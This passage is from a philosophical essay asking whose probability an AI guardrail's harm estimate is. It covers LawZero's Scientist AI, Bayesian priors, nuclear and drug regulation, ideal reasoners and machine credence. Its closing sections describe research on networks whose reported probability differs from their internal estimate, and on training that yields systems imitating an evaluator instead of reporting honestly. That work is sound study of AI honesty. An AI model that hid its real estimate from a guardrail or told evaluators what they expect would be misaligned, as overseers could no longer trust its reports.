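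A more sophisticated average won't help. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that if two people who maximise expected utility differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the only way to maximise expected utility and respect every preference they share is to copy one of them outright. They assumed that a prize's value doesn't depend on the circumstances in which you receive it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) dropped this assumption in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* and found that, even then, a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

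On Savage's approach, we infer an agent's credence from its preferences. If an agency's preferences have to respect whatever its members agree on, the only credence we can infer from them will usually be that of a single member. This makes it awkward to say that the agency has a credence of its own.

An agency can avoid this problem by having someone other than its assessors set the values. If the legislature fixes the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the assessors need to pool only their probabilities, and a linear average will respect any preference they all share given that threshold. But then the legislature supplies the values and the agency supplies the probabilities, so neither is the single agent that Savage had in mind.

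### Who owns an earthquake probability?

American regulators met these problems when assessing earthquake risk. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States relied on expert assessments and produced significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to use experts in such studies. Engineers have since used its procedure in several countries, and American nuclear operators used it to reassess their sites after the Fukushima disaster. The current version is in the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

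Under the guidelines, the probability distribution should represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its upper and lower limits. The interpretations draw on the data, models and methods of the wider technical community, and the project team may add its own models. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured these interpretations, so assurance has to come from how people carried out the process and from a peer review panel's endorsement.

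The guidelines use "own" in more than one sense. The sponsor, such as a company applying for a reactor licence, pays for the study and owns its products. The experts who present data or argue for a model at workshops are responsible for their own material but do not own the resulting hazard models. A technical integration team evaluates everything and assigns the weights. Its leader must ensure that the members, collectively and individually, take "full intellectual ownership" of the final model.

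The NRC tells reviewers to judge whether the team has adequately justified its models, not whether they agree with the models. The regulator can then accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. The guidelines list questions that have proved useful in regulatory reviews, such as whether the team considered an appropriate range of models and explained its weights. None of them is about the regulator's staff's own probability of an earthquake. When the regulator accepts a study after such a review, it does so in Cohen's sense and for good reasons.

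The team comes closer to ownership as Parker defines it, since the NRC wants members who can build models that express the team's own knowledge and uncertainty. But a member convinced that one model is right must still give weight to its defensible rivals, and must be willing to criticise models she developed herself. The distribution may therefore express what she thinks an impartial observer should conclude, which might not be what she would have bet on before the project began. Interaction between the experts is supposed to narrow this gap. The NRC contrasts its procedure with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts already have the answers and only need to state them.

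The guidelines also limit people's freedom to revise a model when they dislike its output. For early calculations, the NRC suggests dividing all the ground motions by a reference value, so that the team can see which inputs matter without seeing whether the site looks dangerous. This is meant to keep people from steering the model toward a figure they remember from an earlier study, or one that a reactor design can withstand. If a developer finds her posterior unbelievable, the error may be in an input or in her own judgment.

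This would be hard to apply to a guardrail. A SSHAC study concerns a single site or region, and its team members commit themselves for the whole project. An AI certifier could perhaps assemble a team that took ownership of a world model and its prior, but that team, like a developer, could not deliberate over every output. The NRC also tells teams to leave out interpretations they consider indefensible rather than give them a low weight for the sake of inclusiveness. The broad prior that Bengio and colleagues propose would cover a vast number of causal models that no team had examined or defended.

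### How drug regulators deal with priors

In a Bayesian drug trial, the company proposes a prior and the regulator has to decide whether to rely on the result. In its 2010 guidance on medical device trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to discuss their choice of prior with the agency's clinical, engineering and statistical reviewers before a study began. It also warned that priors based on expert opinion could delay approval if members of its advisory panels disagreed with those opinions.

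In January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance for drugs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which is non-binding and not yet in effect. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, quotes the draft's description of a prior as a distribution that "captures the pre-study information". That description refers to evidence but not to anyone's belief. De Finetti would have asked whose opinion of the evidence the prior expresses, since two people can read the same earlier trial differently.

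Under the draft, companies can argue about something more definite than whether a prior is sincere. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies must justify how they incorporate earlier data and show that this won't bias the results. The FDA's summary of the draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), mentions examples of "borrowing" data from previous trials and recommendations on choosing success criteria and evaluating a trial's operating characteristics. Operating characteristics describe how a procedure would perform under various assumptions about the truth, such as how often it would approve a drug that doesn't work.

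With a prior of 0.1 for R, the guardrail begins to allow the action after 240 harmless actions in a row. If R is true, a run that long has a probability of about 9%. With a prior of 0.5, the guardrail requires 459 harmless actions in a row, and the probability of wrongly allowing the action falls to about 1%.

A regulator that wanted an error rate of 1% would therefore have a reason to insist on a prior of 0.5, even if everyone on its staff thought R improbable. The company could agree for the same reason, and nobody would have to believe the prior. But the prior would then set how cautious the guardrail should be, and presenting the resulting harm probability as the regulator's opinion of the risk would be misleading. The check also assumes the theories are right. If the real risk is 1 in 400, an error rate calculated for a risk of 1 in 100 is falsely reassuring.

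### Probabilities for people nobody has met

In his slides *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, the statistician Simon French asks whose probability the "p" in a model is, or whether it is "just *the* probability". He distinguishes three problems, which he traces to a 1983 conference in Valencia. In the *expert problem*, a decision-maker consults a group of experts. In the *group decision problem*, the group itself has to decide. In the *text-book problem*, experts supply probabilities for decisions that nobody has yet defined, to be made by people they may never meet.

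In the expert problem, the probability that matters is clearly the decision-maker's. She treats the experts' figures as data and revises her own opinion, as Williamson and Goldstein's analyst does with the output of her models. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify restrictive conditions under which this kind of updating gives the same answer as geometric pooling. In the group decision problem, the members need a number to act on together, and they can accept a pooled one for that purpose.

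An agency that publishes a harm probability of 8.6 in 100,000 may not know whether a hospital, a bank or an army will rely on it, or what each of them stands to lose. It could instead publish the two theories, and say that the data favour S by 50 to 1 and that the verdict changes when the prior for R passes one third. Readers could then put in their own priors, and the resulting probabilities would be theirs. This is quick with two theories, but no reader could supply a prior over more theories than anyone can list. The guardrail also has to work without input from readers, so somebody has to fix a prior in advance.

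## Can the probability belong to an idealized agent?

Real assessors start from different priors, overlook evidence and make mistakes in arithmetic. An agency could try to avoid these problems by saying that its number is the degree of belief a perfectly rational reasoner would have given the same evidence. The figure of 2.3 in 100,000 could then be a degree of belief even though no developer or regulator holds it. This idea has a long history, though some of the philosophers whose views are closest to it don't refer to an ideal reasoner.

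### Logical probability and Jaynes's robot

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Evidence sometimes entails a conclusion, but more often it supports the conclusion only to some degree, which Keynes took to be the degree of confidence it is rational to have. This degree doesn't depend on what anyone actually thinks, and a person can get it wrong, as she can get a proof wrong. Keynes also held that many of these probabilities have no numerical value, and that nobody can even rank some of them against each other, so his view does not guarantee a guardrail a numerical probability of harm. Ramsey objected more fundamentally that he could not perceive any such relations, and he suspected that other people couldn't either.

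In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to put a number on how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. He began with a formal language and gave a weight to every complete description of the world that the language can express. The degree of confirmation is the total weight of the descriptions that make both the evidence and the hypothesis true, divided by the total weight of those that make the evidence true. Once someone has chosen the language and the weights, this number can be calculated.

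In his posthumous *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes invites readers to design a robot that reasons about uncertain claims. The robot must represent plausibility by real numbers, agree broadly with common sense, and be consistent. To be consistent, it must get the same answer whenever it can reach a conclusion in two ways, use all the relevant evidence it has, and assign the same plausibilities in two problems if it has equivalent information about them. Building on the work of another physicist, Richard Cox, Jaynes argued that such a robot has to follow the usual rules of probability, including Bayes' rule. De Finetti had defended these rules by arguing that someone who breaks them can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money. Jaynes's robot has no money to lose, so the reason it follows the rules is that its designers want it to be consistent.

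### Evidential probability and the impartial observer

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (not the statistician who worked with Goldstein) also thinks that evidence makes hypotheses probable or improbable regardless of anyone's opinion. His *E = K, but what about R?* equates a person's evidence with everything they know, so the probability of a hypothesis on their evidence is its probability conditional on all their knowledge. True evidence can still mislead. It may make an innocent woman's guilt highly probable if someone has skilfully framed her.

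Williamson doesn't identify this probability with anyone's credence, not even an ideal reasoner's. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues roughly as follows. Suppose a logical truth is so complicated that, on our evidence, it is highly probable that nobody is confident of it. But a perfectly rational reasoner would be confident of every logical truth, so if it knew its own credences, it would reject the claim that nobody is confident of this one.

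Adding an ideal reasoner to the world could change the probability of the harm being assessed. Suppose an attack will succeed unless somebody notices a subtle mathematical flaw in a cipher, and our evidence makes it very likely that nobody will. A perfect reasoner would notice the flaw at once, so a world that included one would be safer than ours. Anyone who reads a harm probability as an ideal reasoner's credence should therefore treat the reasoner as an observer who takes no part in events.

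SHELF, a method for eliciting probabilities from groups of experts, relies on a spectator of this sort. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who helped to develop the method, asks of any combined distribution, "Whose probability distribution is this?" He thinks that an average of the experts' distributions represents nobody's belief, and he doubts that a compromise represents the group's. In 2014 he ran a SHELF workshop on how many long-term illnesses people in the UK aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Five experts first wrote down their own judgements in private, which differed widely. After a discussion, they had to agree on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after seeing the evidence and listening to the arguments. They could keep their own opinions while doing so.

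Unlike Jaynes's robot, the observer needs people to state its probabilities, and people have biases. O'Hagan once asked participants in his courses for the probability that a census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. On average, those asked about 8 million first gave higher answers to both questions, although the order wouldn't affect an ideal observer's answers.

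### LawZero's idealized scientist

LawZero's descriptions of its design can be read in a similar way. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the Scientist AI to "a selfless idealized and platonic scientist". Bengio and colleagues use the target posterior as their standard of honesty, on the grounds that it is not distorted by any aim beyond the answer. They call the network disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions. A flawless reasoner with the same prior and dataset would have the target posterior as its credence, though they don't describe it as an ideal agent's credence.

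An idealized scientist who doesn't care what happens has no preferences about outcomes, so one can't infer its credences from such preferences the way Ramsey and Savage did. One could give it a single preference, for a lower penalty under a rule like de Finetti's squared error, and take its credences to be the numbers it would report. Or one could follow Keynes and hold that the evidence determines what it is rational to believe. The scientist then only illustrates the relation between evidence and conclusion, and the theory works equally well without it.

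### Which ideal agent?

In the worked example, a flawless reasoner with a prior of 0.1 for theory R lets the action pass, and an equally flawless one with a prior of 0.5 blocks it. Coherence alone doesn't determine which of them is ideal, or even rule out people who are badly wrong. Williamson points out that a Holocaust denier may do very well by subjective standards if he is consistent and blinkered enough.

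Carnap ran into this problem himself. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he described a whole family of methods, one for each value of a parameter λ. If a language distinguishes k kinds of outcome, and one kind has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs next is

(s + λ/k) / (n + λ)

For the record of 390 harmless actions, with harmful and harmless as the two kinds of outcome, setting λ to 2 gives harm a probability of 1 in 392, far above the guardrail's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Setting it to 0.01 gives about 1.3 in 100,000, well below the threshold. The probability also depends on the language's vocabulary. If the language divides harmless outcomes into three kinds, so that k is 4, the probability of harm with λ at 2 falls to about 1 in 800 on the same record.

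Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours theories with short descriptions, which seems less arbitrary because it resembles Occam's razor. Bengio's earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, gives an example in which a theory whose description is L bits long gets a prior proportional to 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the prior. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and somebody has to choose that language.

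Suppose that in one language the prior odds of R against S are 1 to 9, as before. An engineer then switches to another language in which each theory makes the same predictions as it did in the first and S is the same length, but R is 10 bits longer. The 10 extra bits divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, giving 1 to 9,216. If R is instead 10 bits shorter in the new language, the odds rise to 1,024 to 9. In both cases, the record of harmless actions still favours S by 50 to 1.

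| Length of R in the new language | Prior odds, R to S | Odds after the record | Harm probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 1 to 9,216 | 1 to 460,800 | about 1 in a million | pass |
| Unchanged | 1 to 9 | 1 to 450 | about 2.3 in 100,000 | pass |
| 3 bits shorter | 8 to 9 | 8 to 450 | about 1.8 in 10,000 | fail |
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 to 9 | 1,024 to 450 | about 7 in 1,000 | fail |

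The highest harm probability is several thousand times the lowest. Three bits are enough to reverse the verdict, fewer than the eight usually needed to store one typed letter. Jaynes required his robot to assign the same plausibilities whenever it had equivalent information. Changing the notation adds no information about the world, so a robot whose plausibilities changed with the notation would violate this requirement.

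Bengio and colleagues also note that many programs can express the same causal model. If a prior treats each program as a separate hypothesis, a language with 1,024 equally short ways of writing R gives R the same prior probability as a language with a single way that is 10 bits shorter. The researchers want their system to learn which programs are equivalent.

Defenders of these priors can appeal to a theorem that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov found independently in the 1960s. The length of a theory's shortest description differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant, because one can always put a translation program in front. This constant is the same for every theory, so enough data will outweigh it. In the example, an agent whose language makes R 10 bits shorter needs about 930 harmless actions in a row before it lets the action pass, instead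 of 240. That delay might be tolerable, but a translation program of only 100 bytes allows a difference of 800 bits, which would take about 55,000 more harmless actions to undo if it favoured R. The theorem is therefore of little help if people must prevent the harm the first time.

One can also choose the language deliberately. Bengio observes that a theory people already know could have a very short description, because one could cite its entry in an encyclopedia. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one entry among a million, whereas a new theory has to be spelled out. This gives established science a higher prior probability, which seems sensible. But it also makes the ideal agent's prior depend on what people have already written, so if theory R describes a kind of failure that nobody has written about, its prior will be much lower. The higher prior for published theories may also count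 some evidence twice, since scientists often proposed those theories to explain data that the system will later learn.

Bengio and colleagues connect the neutrality they want in a prior with the requirement that theories should gain or lose weight only according to how well they explain the data, regardless of what deploying the system would bring about. The prior in each row of the table could be neutral in this sense. The design picks out whichever of the four reasoners uses the language the engineers happened to choose, even if a follower of Keynes would be right to insist that only one of the four is truly rational.

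### What the ideal agent hasn't read

Carnap held that anyone who applies inductive logic should use all the available evidence. Eagle's *Probability and Inductive Logic* (2023) likewise treats the overall support for a hypothesis as its probability given the total evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that the target posterior predicts what one can reasonably anticipate given all the available information. In practice, that information is the contents of a dataset that people have assembled and then frozen.

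Leaving out even one piece of evidence can reverse a conclusion. Williamson gives the example of a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. According to one reliable report, the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50, so the probability that it is odd is 25/26. According to another, it is either 50 or an odd number between 51 and 99, which also gives a probability of 25/26. Together, the reports show that the number is 50, which is even.

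A much smaller omission can change the guardrail's decision. Suppose the dataset lacks one incident report that is five times as likely if R is true as if S is true. Including the report raises the odds of R from 1:450 to 1:90 and the harm probability to about 1.1 in 10,000, so the guardrail blocks the action.

LawZero's rules for turning sources into statements are meant to keep falsehoods out of the dataset, but they can't make it complete. Williamson describes a recruiter who carefully reads only the CVs of candidates whose race and gender he prefers. He may know everything he believes about the candidates, and his evidence may favour the person he picks, but he is at fault for not looking hard enough. Similarly, a developer who logs every harmless action but few incidents could produce a truthful but lopsided dataset. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has curated the data adversarially,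 and that the data become fully informative about the world's causal structure as the dataset grows without limit. Neither requirement ensures that a particular finite dataset contains the incident report.

One can reply by asking what the ideal agent would believe if it knew only what is in the dataset. It is easier to check whether a report is in a dataset than whether something is part of a person's evidence in Williamson's sense. For example, a man who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra thinks he knows he has seen a zebra, so he is wrong about what his evidence includes.

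But this reply makes it unclear whose evidence the probability is based on. On Williamson's account, evidence is what some particular person knows. No one knows everything in a very large dataset, and the people who work with the system all know things that aren't in it. Some records that the system treats as facts may also be false, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors will occur, though rarely. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a posterior conditional on a false record is not a probability on anybody's evidence.

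### Errors in the approximation

Even if people agreed on the prior and the dataset, the network would only approximate the target posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that in practice it will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. For instance, it might assign a probability of 1.5 in 100,000 to a harmful cyberattack, 1.0 in 100,000 to a harmful laboratory leak, and 2.3 in 100,000 to one or the other. If the two can't both happen, the last figure should be 2.5 in 100,000, so no ideal agent has all three credences.

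A single number can't be incoherent on its own, but that is a weak defence. Suppose the target is 2.3 in 100,000 and the network returns 1.2 in 10,000. A perfect reasoner whose prior for R was about 0.38 would reach the same number as the network. If the probability can belong to any ideal agent, almost any wrong number the network gives for this action will match some ideal agent's degree of belief.

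The output is more plausibly an estimate of one particular ideal credence, as 3.14 is an estimate of π. Whether the target posterior is below a threshold of 1 in 10,000 is a mathematical question, and an approximate answer can settle it if the error is small enough. Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a margin for this error. An output of 2.3 in 100,000 is safely under the threshold if the network is within 5 in 100,000 of the target, but not if the network might be off by 1 in 10,000.

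Somebody still has to judge how large the error might be. The ideal agent can't, because it never miscalculates and has no doubts about its arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this uncertainty to future work.

The most dangerous error, according to Bengio's earlier post, is to miss a plausible theory altogether. A network that missed R would report a harm probability of about 1 in a million whatever prior the designers had given R. Sampling theories from the network wouldn't reveal the gap, because it would hardly ever produce R. Bengio suggests searching with a more exploratory model and making sure the network considers the theories people have already written down. The network could then miss only theories that humans had also missed.

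### Why care what the ideal agent thinks?

Suppose a perfect calculation shows that the ideal agent, whose prior for R is 0.1, would put the probability of harm at 2.3 in 100,000. A person who shares that prior and has no other evidence has an excellent reason to care about the result, because she learns from it what her own opinions imply. An assessor whose prior for R is 0.5 learns only what someone with a different prior would conclude. To change her mind, someone would have to show that she should have started at 0.1, and calling the agent ideal doesn't show that.

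Many people have no opinion about R, let alone about every causal model that a computer program can express. The ideal agent at least gives them a starting point. They might adopt it because they need one and other people can agree to use the same one, but this practical reason doesn't show that the agent's prior is more rational than another. The experts in a SHELF workshop have a stronger reason to accept the impartial observer's verdict, since they have argued about what it should be. Nobody holds such a discussion about what LawZero's idealized scientist would believe about a particular action.

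Even someone who shares the ideal agent's prior and evidence shouldn't always act as it would. Williamson warns that the theory of knowledge becomes uninteresting if we idealize away too many of the limitations of real knowers, and one of those limitations, uncertainty about whether a calculation is correct, affects the decision here. An ideal agent that calculated a harm probability of 9 in 100,000 could allow the action because it would know that the figure was correct. Engineers who got the same figure from a network, but thought the true value might be a fifth higher, would have good reason to block it.

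## Could the machine itself be the believer?

Unlike the imaginary ideal agent, the network that returns the harm probability is real, so the probability may be the network's own credence. LawZero's description of a system that reports its beliefs honestly suggests this reading. Whether a network can have a credence depends on what having one requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three accounts of machine credence

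On a *dispositional* account, having a credence means being disposed to make certain choices, like the ones in Ramsey's gambles and de Finetti's bets.

On an *interpretive* account, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it as a whole. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) traces this approach to the 1970s. Donald Davidson wanted to work out what a person believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. Lewis's interpreter also works out how strongly the person holds each belief, so the account covers credences.

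On a *representational* account, a system has a credence if something inside it stands for the probability and affects what the system does next.

Chalmers hopes that researchers will one day build a "thought logging" program that lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program whose log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the move. He suggests a looser notion of attitude to avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds. On this notion, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. If we accept it, we can easily agree that the network has something like a credence in harm, but we still have to find its value.

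Behaviour alone may not reveal what probability the machine assigns to harm. The computer scientist Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. With a guardrail, even ordinary ones leave the probability unsettled. An observer who sees only which actions pass could conclude that the guardrail blocks actions with a harm probability above 1 in 10,000, because the harm is 10,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. She could equally well conclude that all the probabilities are ten times higher and the harm is only 1,000 times as bad. Wilder thinks an interpreter has to compare the system with what a rational agent ought to believe in its circumstances. But what a rational agent ought to believe depends on its prior, so this standard doesn't pick out one probability either.

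### Looking inside the network

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the model for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that helps to determine what the model writes. To find out which of two claims a person thinks is likelier, you can offer her a dollar if the claim she picks turns out to be true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect all of its weights and internal activity, change any part of them and watch what happens to the output.

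Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They reply that these critics confuse what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people still came to track the truth about some things as a by-product.

The usual tool is a *probe*, a separate program that receives part of the network's internal state, but not the text, and has to work out whether the text is true. A probe might succeed by detecting something else, such as whether a sentence sounds familiar. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

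- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about things the model has had a good chance to learn.
- *Coherence*: its values fit together, so that a claim and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state marks truth in different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested these conditions with probes. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting their internal activity in the direction the probe associated with truth reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate.

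Coherence matters a great deal for a guardrail, because a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000 passes and one of 2.0 in 10,000 doesn't, although both mean that harm almost certainly won't happen. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may not distinguish these two probabilities. Researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe, as Chalmers notes, and nobody has a list of correct harm probabilities. He also notes that the method doesn't obviously extend to probabilities.

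In the worked example, suppose researchers find a state in the network that seems to encode the posterior probability of theory R, which is 1 in 451. They could at least test whether the network uses that state to estimate harm. If they raise the encoded probability to 1 in 51 and leave everything else alone, the harm probability should rise from 2.3 in 100,000 to about 20 in 100,000. If it doesn't change, the network isn't using that state.

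### What language models' choices reveal

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) studied how nine language models behaved on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

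Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case, three about the event's probability and 13 that required a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, a model might have to decide whether to act if the rule was to act when the probability was above 10%, whether to take a bet that gained nine points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't, and whether to act if a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who maximises expected value would decide the same way in all three.

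If a model has a credence about a case, one number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. The weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

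They also checked how much they could learn just by asking for a probability. For the best models, this one answer had over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other answers. For instance, if the inferred number put 90% of cases in the right order, where chance would put 50%, the single answer would put at least 86% in the right order.

This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability is closely connected to its decisions. But the lowest threshold Smolin and Wilder tested was 5%, which is 500 times the guardrail's threshold of 1 in 10,000. To test the guardrail's threshold, they would have needed a bet that gained 9,999 points or lost one. When they fitted their statistical model, they also treated any stated probability below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000, so answers of 2.3 in 100,000 and 1.2 in a million would have counted as the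 same.

It's also unclear what has the credence. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The credence may therefore belong partly to a particular run of the model and not to the model as such.

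LawZero's network raises a similar question. Bengio and colleagues let it answer a query directly, or more slowly by averaging over explanatory statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. If the quick answer were 2.3 in 100,000 and the slow one 1.5 in 10,000, someone would have to decide which was the network's credence.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a larger gap between models' choices and their explanations. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. These estimates predicted the models' choices on 100 new problems 80.4% of the time. But the attribute a model named matched the one that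 best explained its choice only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% to 85% across models and subject areas.

The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when it replaced durability. Freedman and Toni also used a simple statistical model to infer which attribute best explained a choice, and that inference could be wrong. They conclude that the models have a "superficial belief", meaning the models behave as if they had stable priorities but can describe them only imperfectly. Freedman and Toni tested fairly small models, and on reasons rather than probabilities, so their result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. People, too, often know how confident they are without knowing why. Still, an official who asks a network why it gave an action a low harm probability shouldn't trust the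 explanation much.

Freedman and Toni also cite their 2025 finding that the credences language models report don't satisfy the basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder's result doesn't contradict this, because they inferred a number for one event at a time and didn't test whether the numbers for related events were consistent. They observe that people violate the axioms as well, and we don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs.

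That seems a fair defence of rough beliefs, but a weaker one of a precise harm probability. Suppose the network's estimates for the cyberattack and the laboratory leak are 8 and 6 in 100,000, but its estimate for one or the other is only 9 in 100,000. The action passes if the guardrail uses the combined estimate, but fails if it adds the two separate estimates to get 14 in 100,000. The network may have some degree of confidence that harm is unlikely, but it has no single credence that determines whether the action passes.

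### A predictor with no preferences

The models in these experiments at least had decisions to make, but LawZero wants its network to have no preferences about how the world turns out. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the actions available to a system. It proposes a system that is highly intelligent but has little of the other two. In this sense, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to fit its observations is not.

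This makes it hard to say that the network believes anything on a dispositional account. Like the idealized scientist, the network has no preferences from which Ramsey's method could infer credences. If credences are patterns in an agent's choices, then a network that works as LawZero intends has no credences, and the more disinterested LawZero makes its predictor, the fewer beliefs the predictor can honestly report.

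The guardrail's designers set its threshold, so the preference behind what it allows or blocks is theirs. One could argue that the guardrail still makes choices, even if the network doesn't. If the designers varied the threshold, the guardrail would allow the action at 2.5 in 100,000 and block it at 2.0 in 100,000, which would determine the probability much as Ramsey's gambles do. But the guardrail only compares the network's output with the threshold. If a bug changed the output on its way to the guardrail, the guardrail would act on the wrong number just as reliably.

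Developers adjust the network to reduce a penalty for error, but this doesn't show that it prefers to be accurate. What training rewards doesn't tell us what the trained network wants, if it wants anything. Inferring such a preference from training repeats the mistake of critics who say that a language model only predicts words. LawZero's researchers also have reason to hope the network has no such preference. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor with an incentive to be right could choose estimates that make themselves come true. For example, publishing a high probability of a bank run might start one.

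The representational reply is more promising. Herrmann and Levinstein don't mention preferences in their conditions. A network meets the use condition if its estimate of R helps determine its estimate of harm, whether or not it cares about either. On this view, a network without preferences can have credences if it has the right kind of internal state.

It is still unclear whether that state is a credence or just part of a calculation. The developers train the network to approximate the target posterior, so its internal state might represent what Bayes' rule yields from a certain prior and dataset. An actuary might similarly work out what a rival firm's assumptions imply about the risk of a flood. She has the number in mind and uses it in her report, but she uses a different number when she insures her own house, which shows that she doesn't believe the first. The network makes no such decisions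 for itself, so we can't apply this test to it. A defender of the representational account can reply that the actuary has two estimates of the flood risk, while the network may have only one of harm. If so, it has no other estimate that better qualifies as its belief.

### Output, internal state and target posterior

If the network has more than one estimate, its internal state may differ from its output, and both may differ from the target posterior. Suppose the designers gave R a prior of 0.5, so the target posterior for harm is 2.0 in 10,000 and the guardrail should block the action.

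| Internal state | Output | Output matches target? | Output matches internal state? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 in 100,000 | 2.3 in 100,000 | no | yes | pass |
| 2.3 in 100,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 | yes | no | fail |
| 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.3 in 100,000 | no | no | pass |

By Bengio and colleagues' standard of honesty, the target posterior, only the network in the second row is honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. If we extend their definition to reports of probabilities, only the network in the first row is honest. (Without the extension, the definition is too coarse for a guardrail. Asked whether the action will do harm, every network in the table could honestly answer no, because harm is less likely than not.)

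The third row is the most worrying, because the network contains the right number but the guardrail never receives it. LawZero's main protection against this is the Explainer, which has to state the hypotheses it relies on in ordinary language. The network then gives each hypothesis a probability, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't put into words, and the Explainer would never state them. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require extracting all of these beliefs. A network could cause the kinds of harm they consider only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way over many queries, or by a very large amount, and they expect such networks to be rare. That argument doesn't rule out a single gap like the one in the third row.

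When a question is about something developers can't observe, they have to reward answers that agree with the best guess of an evaluator, either a person or an automatic procedure. Friedl and colleagues prove that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty. For example, an AI system trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct may instead learn to predict what the engineer would say, even if all the labels are right. The difference appears only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

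Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, and the training method cannot favour one system over another if both do as well as possible by the training objective. Then training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Another theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If a system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every system that does as well as possible under all conditions will imitate the evaluator.

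An incident log could serve the same role for a guardrail as the evaluator. Imagine that the log records every harm during training, but after deployment the operators miss nine harms in ten. During training, nobody could tell from a network's answers whether it had learned to predict harm or entries in the log. After deployment, a network that predicts harm might return 2.0 in 10,000 for an action, which the guardrail would block, while one that predicts log entries would return 2.0 in 100,000 for the same action, which the guardrail would allow.

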